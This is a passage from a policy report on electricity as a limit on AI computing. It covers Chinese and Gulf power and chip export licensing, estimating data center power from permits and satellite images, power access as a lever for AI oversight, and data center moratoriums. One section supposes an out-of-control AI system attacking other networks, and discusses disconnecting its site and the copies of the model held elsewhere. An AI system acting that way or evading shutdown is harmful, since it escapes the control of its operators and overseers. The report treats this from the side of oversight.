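One gigawatt is enough to run 400,000 accelerators, so a country with that many gains nothing from more power. Running 1.59 million would take 2.3 gigawatts, and one gigawatt would run fewer than half of them. Abundant power therefore weakens the controls once China can get more chips than it could have run on a smaller power supply.

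Chinese factories could eventually produce that many. Graylin says US limits on chipmaking equipment have held back companies such as Huawei in the short term but have sped up work on domestic alternatives, which are still one or two generations behind. If Chinese factories become able to make mediocre chips in large numbers, China will have enough electricity to run them all. The limits on chipmaking equipment would then matter more than the limits on finished chips.

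The United States could also allow more chips into China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal for certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review. One condition, published in the Federal Register, limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half of what US customers receive for domestic use. If US customers bought a million of NVIDIA's H200 chips for domestic use, China could buy up to 500,000. At about 1,750 watts of site power each, those chips would need 875 MW, which China could probably supply quickly. But Graylin cites remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggesting that NVIDIA had sold no H200s to China. The Chinese government requires its companies to get approval before buying them.

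Smuggled chips are also more useful in a country with spare power, because the buyer can switch them on without waiting years for a grid connection. China's abundant power therefore gives the United States more reason to enforce its chip export controls.

### Cheap power for domestic chips, and idle data centers

Chinese local governments use electricity prices to help domestic chipmakers. The Financial Times reported that authorities in provinces including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centers that used Chinese chips. Technology companies had complained about the cost of running the less efficient domestic chips.

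The subsidy can cancel most or all of that cost. If a company replaces its H20s with domestic chips that need 50 percent more power, and its electricity price halves, its bill falls by a quarter:

1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

Even with the 2.3-fold difference between the Huawei and NVIDIA systems, the bill would rise by only 15 percent. The subsidy gives Chinese chipmakers customers they might otherwise lose to NVIDIA, and that income could help pay for new factories. Cheap power might therefore weaken the controls over several years, even though it adds little computing now.

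Many Chinese data centers have had power but little useful work. Chinese news outlets cited by MIT Technology Review in March 2025 reported that up to 80 percent of the country's newly built computing capacity was idle. Inexperienced investors had rushed to build after 2023, often in remote areas with cheap electricity that were too far from users to answer their requests quickly. Demand has grown since, so the idle share may now be much lower.

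These data centers show that cheap power and a finished building don't guarantee useful computing. But if accelerators inside them were also idle, China's total number of chips wasn't the immediate limit either. Leading AI companies were probably short of good chips in well-connected places while weaker chips sat unused elsewhere.

### Why American companies look to the Gulf

American companies, by contrast, can buy the best chips but may have to wait for power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the finances of a 100 MW data center in ten countries. In their model, a one-year delay in the United States lowers the data center's total value of roughly $10 billion by about $550 million, while doubling the price of electricity lowers it by $441 million.

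Most of that $550 million comes from discounting. Big technology companies pay about 6 percent a year for capital after inflation, so moving $10 billion of value back by one year reduces it by almost the same amount:

$10 billion × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.06) ≈ $566 million

The site would earn about $2.4 billion in its first year at full capacity, but in the model this income is mostly postponed, because the company also buys its chips later. The model understates the harm to an AI company that loses customers to a faster rival.

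The United Arab Emirates (UAE) ranks first in the model, and its data centers are worth 3.5 percent more than American ones. Data centers there take about 22 months to start operating, compared with 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. Officials in the UAE can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first. A one-year delay would drop the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

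A two-month advantage is too small to explain the Gulf's appeal, given how uncertain the timelines are. Liu and Eadicicco (2026) report in *Trump helped build the Middle East's AI ambitions* that cheap energy and open land also attracted American companies. Gulf governments' money was another attraction. In May 2025, President Trump announced agreements for large AI data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. OpenAI, Oracle, NVIDIA, Cisco and SoftBank are building Stargate UAE. In Saudi Arabia, Amazon and NVIDIA are working with Humain, a state-backed company.

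The largest plan is a 5 GW campus led by G42, the UAE's main AI company. If 5 GW is its total site power, it could run about 1.4 million Blackwell Ultras. At full power all year, it would use 44 TWh, or about 5 percent of the electricity the Gulf countries produced in 2023. A few campuses of this size would seriously strain the region's grids, so the Gulf can host only some of the chips that the United States can't power.

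### Chip licenses for the UAE

The UAE has power for these projects but needs American permission to buy the chips. Until July 2026, even large American companies such as Microsoft needed licenses to send advanced chips to their own UAE data centers, and approval could take months. That month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE into a group of countries that get more favorable export treatment. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that the change followed Emirati airstrikes on Iran and help in keeping oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz.

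According to The Bulwark's *How Iran Blew Up Trump's Gulf AI Deals*, state-backed Emirati companies can now buy millions of AI chips without the security conditions that the administration had promised. The exemption is narrower than that. Akin Gump's *BIS Upgrades the UAE From Country Group D to Country Group A* explains that advanced chips for the UAE still need a license unless an exception applies. The exceptions come from Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) and EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026):

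| Buyer in the UAE | Access to advanced chips | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | No license needed | Excludes state-owned companies |
| G42 and its affiliate Core42 | No license needed until April 2027 | Must become US companies to keep this status |
| Eight US companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI | No license needed | Covers their UAE projects |
| MGX, a state AI investment fund | License needed | BIS intends to "favorably review" applications |

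The passage Skadden quotes gives G42 and Core42 a deadline of April 10, 2027, while Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* says their approval expires on April 6. The rule doesn't explain what becoming a US company means. Emirati officials have indicated that American investors would own most of G42, but June Park, a political economist interviewed by EnterpriseAM, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the exemption without restructuring the company.

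This condition might give the United States lasting legal authority over G42, whereas a license requirement mainly gives it control over the next shipment. It's less clear whether Washington would enforce the deadline against a wartime ally. The UAE's national security adviser, who controls G42, joined a 2025 deal to invest $500 million in a Trump family cryptocurrency company. Democrats call this a conflict of interest, which the White House denies.

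### Controlling chips after they leave the country

Building abroad also creates a risk that Chinese companies will rent the chips they can't import. On November 19, 2026, BIS put a rule into effect to prevent this. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center worldwide that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The limit also covers companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo.

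The limit equals the computing power of about 750 of NVIDIA's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 1,750 watts of site power each, those chips would need 1.3 MW. The owner of a 100 MW site could exceed the limit by renting little more than 1 percent of it to Chinese customers. Splitting the work among connected sites doesn't avoid the rule, because BIS adds their computing power together.

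Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the checks that go with the rule. Exporters have to find out whether Chinese companies own or control the data center's customers. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the Chinese use. Computing used only to recommend products or content to users is exempt.

Data centers that exceeded the limit before the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. Those without one after that risk restrictions on future exports, which matter little to a data center that already has all the chips it needs.

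BIS also now requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that BIS reviews applications under the remote-access rule case by case. The rule therefore restricts Chinese access without banning it outright, and its effect will depend on how many licenses BIS grants.

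### After the Iran war

Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026 and damaged another in Bahrain. A second site in Bahrain was damaged in April. Amazon said in September that it still couldn't restore service in Bahrain or parts of the UAE, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

Construction on more than $100 billion of major Gulf projects has generally continued, with some delays. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the UAE is reconsidering its 5 GW campus. One option is to spread the data centers across the country, which would make them harder to destroy in one attack but require more power lines and substations. In October, the speaker of Iran's parliament warned governments in the region not to give land or energy to AI companies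 that he accused of helping Iran's enemies.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also modeled the war's effects. If the war delays projects by six months and raises construction and insurance costs somewhat, the UAE falls 1.7 percent behind the United States. If a longer war delays projects by a year and raises costs more, the UAE falls to sixth place, 7.8 percent behind.

These estimates may understate the cost of insurance. They use yearly premiums of 0.5 to 1 percent of the investment, but the paper also cites an estimate that the cost of $100 million of war coverage had risen to $5 million, or 5 percent. At Patel's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, a 100 MW site costs about $5 billion, so insuring all of it at 5 percent would cost $250 million. If that were the yearly price, two years of insurance would cost almost as much as a one-year delay in the United States. A company could insure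 only part of the site, but it would bear the remaining risk itself.

On November 20, President Trump threatened to penalize American companies that build data centers abroad, saying that China would otherwise take them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). Rainey (2026), in *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies*, notes that Trump had not discussed the idea with his staff and gave no details. Such penalties would work against the July rule, which made it easier for eight American companies to build in the UAE. They would also leave companies that can't get power at home with fewer places to build.

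### The Carnegie proposal for allied hosts

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want American companies to build more of their data centers in democracies. They propose an informal coalition whose members would approve one another's AI investments faster and work together on supply chains and safety research. They also suggest the United States could give members easier access to advanced chips. Each country would speed up its own permits and grid connections instead of subsidizing data centers that are already profitable.

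The case for the proposal rests partly on electricity. The United States generates less than China, but adding its major allies closes much of the gap, and adding India puts the coalition well ahead. This comparison has the same weakness as the argument that China wins on power, because national totals are a poor guide to where a company can connect a new data center next year. The allies' slow grid connections are therefore a bigger problem for the proposal than their total generation. In the model, opening a data center takes 40 months in South Korea and 42 in Germany.

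The case for spreading the risk is stronger. A drone strike, a new law or a shortage of cooling water in one country would affect only part of the coalition's computing. Hosts with independent courts and a free press might also reveal misuse or accidents sooner. But companies would have to follow more national rules, and a coalition with many members would find it harder to agree on export conditions.

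American policy is moving away from parts of the proposal. The paper cites the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers for chip access, as one model for favoring allies. BIS had already declined to enforce that rule and formally rescinded it in November. If President Trump carries out his threat, American companies would pay a penalty for building in allied countries too.

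### Who gains leverage when chips move abroad

A power shortage in the United States barely weakens its leverage over China, because China's shortage is of chips. The shortage can even strengthen American leverage over countries such as the UAE, which have power but can't use it for advanced AI without American chips. The UAE will need new accelerators for years to fill its planned campus and to replace old chips, given the four-year chip lifespan assumed in the model.

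But some control over installed chips does move to the host country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a host government can tax, inspect and regulate a data center. They think a country or bloc with even a single-digit percentage of the world's computing could do real harm by threatening to take it offline. Although the United States can refuse to ship more chips, the UAE can act on those it already has, including by cutting their power.

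This shift would be small if only a few percent of American computing moved abroad. In 2025, about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing was still in the United States. The shift would matter much more if the US government depended on a few hosts and hesitated to enforce its license conditions against them. The April 2027 deadline for G42 and Core42 will give an early indication of whether it hesitates.

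## Access to power as a tool of oversight

The United Arab Emirates could cut the power to American chips on its soil, and every government has the same physical control over data centers within its borders. A government that wants to oversee domestic AI development could use power records to find large computing sites, offer power sooner to companies that accept security or safety duties, or disconnect a site in an emergency. Rules of each kind already exist or have existed, but most were written to address blackouts and electricity bills rather than AI.

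### What filings and permits show

A company that applies for grid power has to describe its plans before it builds anything. In Texas, *S.B. No. 6* sets the rules for new or expanded connections that would take a single site above 75 MW, although the state's utility commission may choose a lower threshold. The customer must prove that it controls the site, disclose duplicate requests, and pay a study fee of at least $100,000. Once connected, it must also describe any backup generators that can carry at least half of its demand. The statute doesn't require any information about the chips or the work they will do.

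A 75 MW site can run about 21,000 Blackwell Ultras, so a regulator with these filings would know about the largest AI sites planned for the Texas grid. It would miss smaller clusters like the 22 MW one used to train GPT-4. The public sees much less, because state public-records law doesn't cover the customer-specific information that ERCOT, the grid operator, obtains from utilities to check compliance. Utilities may share customers' disclosures about duplicate requests only with the commission and ERCOT. To track AI computing through these filings, a federal agency would probably need new legal authority or the state's cooperation.

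The European Union's threshold is much lower. Its Energy Efficiency Directive, as adopted in 2023, requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report every year on matters such as energy use, water use and waste heat. Since 500 kilowatts can power about 200 Blackwell Ultras, the reporting requirement covers almost any site that could matter for advanced AI. But the directive is meant to save energy, and operators don't have to say which models they train. It also exempts data centers that serve only defense and civil protection.

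Outsiders can often learn more from air permits. Diesel generators pollute when they run, so data centers normally need a permit for them, and many local governments put these permits online. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to estimate a site's size from the permits. For example, a permit for 60 generators of 2.5 MW each suggests a site of about 150 MW, because companies often install enough backup for their full demand. But the largest AI data centers increasingly install much less backup, so counting generators can underestimate their size.

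### Estimating power from above

Satellite images can fill some of the gaps. Epoch AI looks for cooling units outside a building, a row of backup generators and a nearby substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. After Epoch AI's researchers read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for newly cleared land. They confirmed that they had found the data centers by comparing the buildings with a known Amazon data center in Indiana.

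The cooling equipment also gives an estimate of size, since nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how capacity depends on features visible from above, such as the number and diameter of the fans. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

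The overhead corrects for heat from power supplies and lighting. At Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, one building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these, the model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit puts the water flow at 144,480 gallons a minute, and by an industry conversion every 3 gallons a minute carry away 4,396 watts:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

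Most estimates are less exact. Where Epoch AI had only an indirect check, such as the number of chips at the site, its results fell between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value. It had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so errors at new sites are probably larger. Its usual error margin, a factor of 1.4, is a better guide to those errors. With that margin, a site estimated at 75 MW could easily have anywhere from 54 to 105 MW, so the estimate cannot prove that its owner has crossed a 75 MW threshold.

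Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause a much bigger error. When Epoch AI treated the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin as cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Checking several kinds of evidence reduces this risk. Epoch AI had six estimates of total power for each building at OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Its researchers also use thermal images from drones to help determine when a data center started operating.

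Epoch AI notes that the huge chillers at large sites are hard to hide, but some data centers do without them. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet one such data center can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing in early December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. It concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, most of them American, so the computing it leaves out isn't necessarily hidden.

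A government could search more widely, but it would have to train its own analysts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to interpret the images. SemiAnalysis sells its satellite-based model instead of publishing it.

### From megawatts to computing

A site's power supply limits how much computing it can do. At 1,750 watts each, 100 MW of total site power runs about 57,000 H100s. An H100 can do at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second with 8-bit numbers, which caps a 100-day training run at the site:

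57,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 10²⁷ calculations

A real run would perform fewer operations, because chips rarely work at their maximum speed and part of the site might hold older chips or ordinary servers. Newer chips would raise the cap, so a regulator who knows only the power supply has to assume that the site has the most efficient chips on the market.

Even an exact figure for the amount of computing wouldn't show what it was used for, because the same chips can train a new model, answer users' questions or choose which advertisements to show. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google as the owner of the site's chips but marks its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, as only a "speculative" user. When an AI company rents from a cloud company, the arrangement for a particular site is often secret.

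Second-by-second meter readings might reveal the sharp swings in demand that are typical of training. But data center operators can smooth these swings cheaply with batteries, which would remove much of the evidence. They have a reason to do so where grid operators limit how fast a site's demand may change.

If a data center generates its own power and never connects to the grid, the utility has no record of its electricity use. Senate Bill 6's disclosure rules apply to customers who request a connection, so a data center with only its own turbines doesn't have to file. Regulators could look at gas deliveries instead. A site with simple-cycle turbines that receives 27 million cubic feet of gas a day is probably generating about 100 MW. Regulators could also use air permits. Cleanview, which traces the equipment behind on-site power projects, finds that these permits often list turbine models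 and capacities. But xAI ran its trailer-mounted turbines in Southaven without such permits. Oversight of off-grid sites would therefore need its own reporting requirement, with satellite images used to check the reports.

### Faster power in return for commitments

President Biden tried to use public land and help with power to get AI companies to accept security and testing duties. His executive order of January 14, 2025, the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), told the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three sites on federal land for frontier AI data centers. Companies would compete for the sites, lease the land and own what they built there. Federal agencies would give priority to their permits and help arrange grid connections. In return, the departments were to write several duties into the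 leases, as far as their legal authority allowed:

- security standards for the site and for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- an agreement with the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute to cooperate on testing models for national-security and other significant risks
- reports on investors, and limits on any that the departments considered a security risk
- regular joint assessments of what the models meant for national security

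The testing duty covered models that a company trained, ran or stored at the site, so a company couldn't avoid it by training a model elsewhere and moving it to federal land afterward. However, the company only had to cooperate with the tests, and the lease terms gave the institute no explicit power to stop a model that did badly.

The order also defined a frontier data center as one that could be used, within a reasonable time, to develop a model about as capable as the best of its day or one that took about as much computing to develop. This definition has no megawatt threshold, so it doesn't go out of date as chips improve, but somebody has to judge which sites meet it.

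A company could avoid all of these duties by building on private land. One reason to do so was that a federal site also required enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour. The departments were due to choose the winners by June 30, 2025, and construction was to begin by January 2026. President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, long before any data center could have operated under it.

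The Trump administration's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), which replaced Biden's order on AI infrastructure, offers many of the same benefits. AI data centers that need more than 100 MW can get faster environmental reviews and access to federal land, and may receive loans, grants or tax incentives. Leases on military land are subject to security considerations, but the order doesn't require companies to protect their model weights or let the government test their models.

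Between the two orders, IFP, a Washington research institute, proposed a bargain based on security alone. It argued that AI companies spend too little on protecting their models from foreign spies because a company that spends more can fall behind its rivals, even though a theft would hurt the whole country. The government could correct this by setting up "Special Compute Zones", where companies could build clusters of at least 5 GW with fast permits and help financing power plants. In return, they would have to invest in security good enough to resist state-backed hackers. IFP considered the security requirements in Biden's order too weak and the order's clean-power rule a mistake, since gas would have to supply much of the power in the near term.

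Faster access to power is a better incentive for companies to invest in security than cheaper electricity. IFP estimates that an H100 data center costs about $45,000 per GPU, or $11,250 a year over four years, and electricity is only about 5 percent of that. Free power would save a company roughly $560 a year per GPU. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay would cost $550 million for a 100 MW site, or about $9,600 for each of the 57,000 H100s it could run. A company that could open its data center a year earlier should be willing to spend a good part of that on security.

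But a fast permit is worth this much only if permits are what is delaying the project. A company waiting for a gas turbine would gain little from one. IFP suggests relieving such shortages with the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industrial supplies. But if turbine factories are already full, this would partly mean making other buyers wait longer. The proposed zones are also so large that no site in Epoch AI's November ranking was projected to reach even half their size by mid-2028, so a company could build at the frontier for years without needing one. And IFP's bargain mainly protects models from theft, which would not make a dangerous model safer in its owner's hands.

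rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones* repeats the proposal, and CFG, a European research group, has adapted it for the European Union. CFG wants a new regulation that would require member states to create zones with common, faster rules for data centers, energy and security. If every country applied the same security rules, a developer couldn't play one off against another.

Other groups would ask for different things in return for faster power or public land. OpenAI has suggested that states offer quick approvals and that local communities receive a share of the computing, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI pitches AI Economic Zones for data center permitting*. The AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* calls for binding renewable-energy requirements and full participation in state utility processes.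 These demands compete because a developer facing too many conditions will choose a private site. Biden's order listed ten sets of lease terms, including clean power, American-made chips and computing for small companies. A government that mainly cares about AI safety would probably do better to ask for less on other issues.

### Disconnection under Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas already requires utilities to be able to switch off new large data centers. In a severe shortage, a grid operator can order firm load shed, in which utilities disconnect customers to keep the grid from collapsing. Under Senate Bill 6, each utility that serves a customer at transmission voltage must have a procedure for cutting that customer's power during firm load shed, and the necessary equipment must be in place before the customer connects. The requirement took effect on June 20, 2025, according to the Texas Utilities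 Code's *Large Load Demand Management Service* (2025), but it covers only customers connected after December 31, 2025.

The 75 MW threshold doesn't apply to this duty, though it does apply to most of the act's other provisions for large customers:

| Provision | Customers covered | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | New or expanded connections that take a site above 75 MW | Utility learns of duplicate requests and backup generators |
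| Backup order | The same, if their generators can carry at least half their demand | In an emergency, the customer must run its generators or cut its load |
| Disconnection | Transmission-voltage customers connected after 2025, except some critical industry | Utility can cut power during firm load shed |
| Paid reduction | Volunteers with at least 75 MW of demand | Customer cuts its load after at least 24 hours' notice |

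The Texas Senate passed the bill without opposition, and the House passed it by 103 votes to 25. Forcibly disconnecting large customers evidently has broad support, at least when the purpose is to keep the grid running.

Boldt's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* describes a draft rule for grid connections that the utility commission voted to publish in March 2026. The rule would cover new connections of at least 75 MW, sites that reach 75 MW for the first time, and additions of at least 75 MW to sites already that large. A company with a 100 MW site could therefore add 70 MW that the rule wouldn't cover. That allowance may be reasonable for grid planning, but 70 MW is enough for another 20,000 Blackwell Ultras.

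### Cutting power in an AI emergency

Suppose officials learn that an AI system at a 1 GW campus in Texas is attacking other companies' networks and that its operator has lost control of it. Senate Bill 6 wouldn't authorize ERCOT to disconnect the campus, because all of the act's powers to cut load depend on the condition of the grid. Officials might find authority in another law, but they would be testing its limits in court during the emergency. A new statute would have to define an AI emergency, the evidence needed to declare one, who can declare it, and how long the declaration can last.

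The decision should probably not belong to a utility or grid operator, whose engineers have no way to judge an AI system. An agency with AI expertise could make it and then instruct the utility. A mistaken shutoff would cost the campus $27 million to $36 million a day, based on a yearly rent of $10 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt. Cloud customers with no part in the incident could also lose service. These losses are a reason to require quick review by a court, though the agency should be able to act before the ruling.

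A sudden loss of 1 GW of demand could also destabilize the grid, so the utility might have to reduce the supply in steps. That would take about 17 minutes under Denmark's limit on changes in demand and 100 minutes under Alberta's.

Backup generators are a bigger obstacle because they can keep the chips running after the utility disconnects the site. This helps in an electricity shortage, and Senate Bill 6 lets ERCOT require customers with enough backup to either run their generators or cut their load. In an AI emergency, it would defeat the purpose of disconnecting the site. The state would also need authority over the generators, and someone at the site to shut them down or stop fuel deliveries. Officials could at least learn from the disclosures under Senate Bill 6 which sites have large generators.

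A willing operator can usually turn off the servers itself, without cutting power to the cooling system or to unaffected customers. A utility's ability to cut power matters most when the operator refuses to help or has lost control of its own systems. Sastry and colleagues discuss more precise methods, such as remote controls built into chips and systems that would require several parties to approve a risky training run. Many of these methods still need research, whereas utilities can already disconnect a site by opening a circuit breaker.

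Cutting power at one site also doesn't stop copies of the model elsewhere. A fast fiber link can send a trillion-parameter model to another site in 16 seconds. AI companies normally run many copies of a released model at several sites, and each copy needs far fewer chips than training does. To shut them all down, officials would need a current list of their locations, which only the AI company and its cloud suppliers are likely to have. That list wouldn't include stolen copies or copies that customers had downloaded.

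Disconnection is therefore a better tool against a large training run than against a model already in wide use. A training run needs one or a few very large sites, and the new model may not yet exist anywhere else. But the company could have saved copies of its progress at other sites and might resume the run there. The security standards in Biden's leases would have made disconnection more useful, since a government has a better chance of shutting down a model if its weights are in only a few well-guarded places.

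### The mandate of energy regulators

Energy regulators have neither the legal mandate nor the training to oversee AI. Senate Bill 6 directs the Texas commission to support business development, limit the cost of unused infrastructure and keep the grid reliable. WIRAB's *Large Load Technical Resource for State Regulators*, a guide for regulators in the western United States, lists questions to ask about data centers and cryptocurrency mines. Its first topic is whether utilities are counting demand that will never appear. A commissioner who asks these questions will learn a lot about how a data center affects the grid, but almost nothing about the risks of the AI models it runs.

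This is a good argument against asking energy regulators to judge AI systems, but a weaker one against using their records. A utility could report the location and demand of every large computing site to a separate AI agency, which would then ask the operators about their chips and models. Sastry and colleagues warn, however, that oversight of computing can leak commercial secrets, threaten privacy and concentrate power. A full list of sites, with their backup generators, would also help anyone planning an attack. The agency would need limits on who could see the records and for what purposes.

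### Why megawatt thresholds go out of date

If AI hardware keeps becoming about 40 percent more efficient each year, the rate that Epoch AI estimates, the computing that needs 75 MW today will need only about 10 MW after six years:

75 MW ÷ 1.4⁶ ≈ 10 MW

| Years from now | Power for the computing of a 75 MW site today (MW) | Computing at a 75 MW site (today = 1) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 75 | 1.0 |
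| 2 | 38 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 20 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 10 | 7.5 |

If computing per megawatt rises 40 percent a year, a power threshold meant to catch a fixed amount of computing would have to fall by about 29 percent a year. Individual sites can change faster than the average. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Omaha site had the computing power of 199,000 H100s in September 2026, on 237 MW of IT power, and projects that it will have the equivalent of 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Its computing per megawatt would then rise 2.7-fold in about two years, compared with about twofold at 40 percent a year.

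75 MW is still a reasonable figure for Senate Bill 6, because a 75 MW site puts the same load on the grid whichever chips it contains. A fixed threshold would also keep catching the leading AI sites as long as they keep growing. But it can miss computing that was once rare and later fits into an ordinary building. After four years of 40 percent annual efficiency gains, the computing done by GPT-4's 22 MW cluster would need less than 6 MW.

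Regulators can avoid part of the problem by measuring computing directly, as the US rule on remote access to chips abroad does. Limits on computing go out of date too, because better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from fewer calculations. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing these limits periodically. Regulators could still use power as a first filter. If every data center above 10 MW had to report the number and type of its chips, regulators would get a few hundred to a little over a thousand reports, judging by Pilz and Heim's 2023 count of sites. Most of those sites would probably have little to do with advanced AI.

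## Refusing or pausing power for data centers

A government can also block a data center before it is built by refusing it a grid connection or a permit it needs. The refusal can cover one site, a county, a state or a whole country. Officials usually call a temporary refusal for a class of projects a moratorium.

The purpose of a moratorium affects how it should work. A pause meant to protect the grid can end when there is enough power and reasonably exempt data centers that generate their own. A pause meant to slow AI would have to cover those data centers too, and would last until its supporters thought AI was safe enough. In 2026, Texas, New York and hundreds of local governments restricted new data centers, almost always to protect the grid, household budgets or the neighborhood. The main proposal to restrict them in order to slow AI is a bill in Congress.

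### The Texas pause

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told ERCOT and the state's utility commission to audit every data center seeking a grid connection, and not to let any more proceed until the audit was complete. The order covered data centers of every type and size, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The order probably didn't cover data centers in the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's region or those that would generate all their own power.

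Abbott closed much of that gap on September 21, when he told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to stop issuing permits for data centers until the audit was done. National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order set no end date. The order affected off-grid sites because gas turbines need air permits and construction sites need stormwater permits.

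Kern reports that two advocacy groups found the agency still gave preliminary approval to three gas plants planned for data centers within days of the order. The groups also noticed that some construction permits were still going through. TCEQ then suspended those permits and replaced its automated filing system with paper applications, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

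ERCOT's audit included more than 250 questions, but Abbott's order did not specify which answers would pass. A developer could answer all of them and still not know whether the project qualified, as National Law Review's *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* points out. By early December, developers had responded for 95 percent of the projects. They were willing to have their answers published for only six of more than 400 projects, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

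Abbott lost his bid for reelection on November 3, and about two weeks later TCEQ resumed normal permit reviews, ending an eight-week pause. The first data center permit afterward appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project at Starbase in South Texas. ERCOT's hold on new large connections was still in place in early December. ERCOT plans to finish the audit by December 10 and discuss it with the utility commission on December 17. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on January 19, has promised a new moratorium until the legislature passes stricter rules.

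### New York and the local moratoriums

New York became the first state to impose a statewide moratorium when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order on July 14. The order pauses state environmental permits for new or expanded data centers that could use at least 50 MW, enough for about 14,000 Blackwell Ultras. According to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*, it exempts projects whose applications were already complete and sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. It doesn't affect local permits. Hochul expects the pause to last about a year, but it ends only when the state finishes an environmental study. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order contains no deadline.

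State legislatures have been slower to act. By March 2026, lawmakers in at least 11 states had introduced bills for a temporary ban, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). Vermont's ban would have lasted until July 2030. A South Dakota committee had already shelved that state's bill. By May, at least 18 state bills and 86 local moratoriums had been proposed, according to data from the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy in ITPro's *AI data center growth stymied by power constraints*. Other trackers give higher local totals. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* cites one that counted at least 100 already adopted, and SemiAnalysis later counted more than 300.

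Many local governments acted before any developer had applied. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists an 18-month pause in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, and a pause in Independence County, Arkansas, that was adopted because of limited water and runs through 2031. These places had few data centers, so a more important case is Loudoun County, at the center of Northern Virginia's data center industry. Its board voted in September to pause new applications, according to a headline carried with DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

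Local governments don't always have the authority to do this. In Hood County, Texas, commissioners rejected a proposed ban after a state senator threatened legal action and told them the county had no power to impose one.

### What voters approved in November

Voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local measures on November 3, but the measures varied more than reports of the results suggest. Many limited data centers instead of banning them. The most common approach was a cap on electrical demand, typically 25 MW, and some measures last only 180 days, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

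Ohio had 21 of the measures. Voters in Urbana, Piqua and three other communities approved outright bans, while four towns banned only data centers above 25 MW, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that one Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. The only measure to fail would have required public hearings before approval of large industrial projects in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

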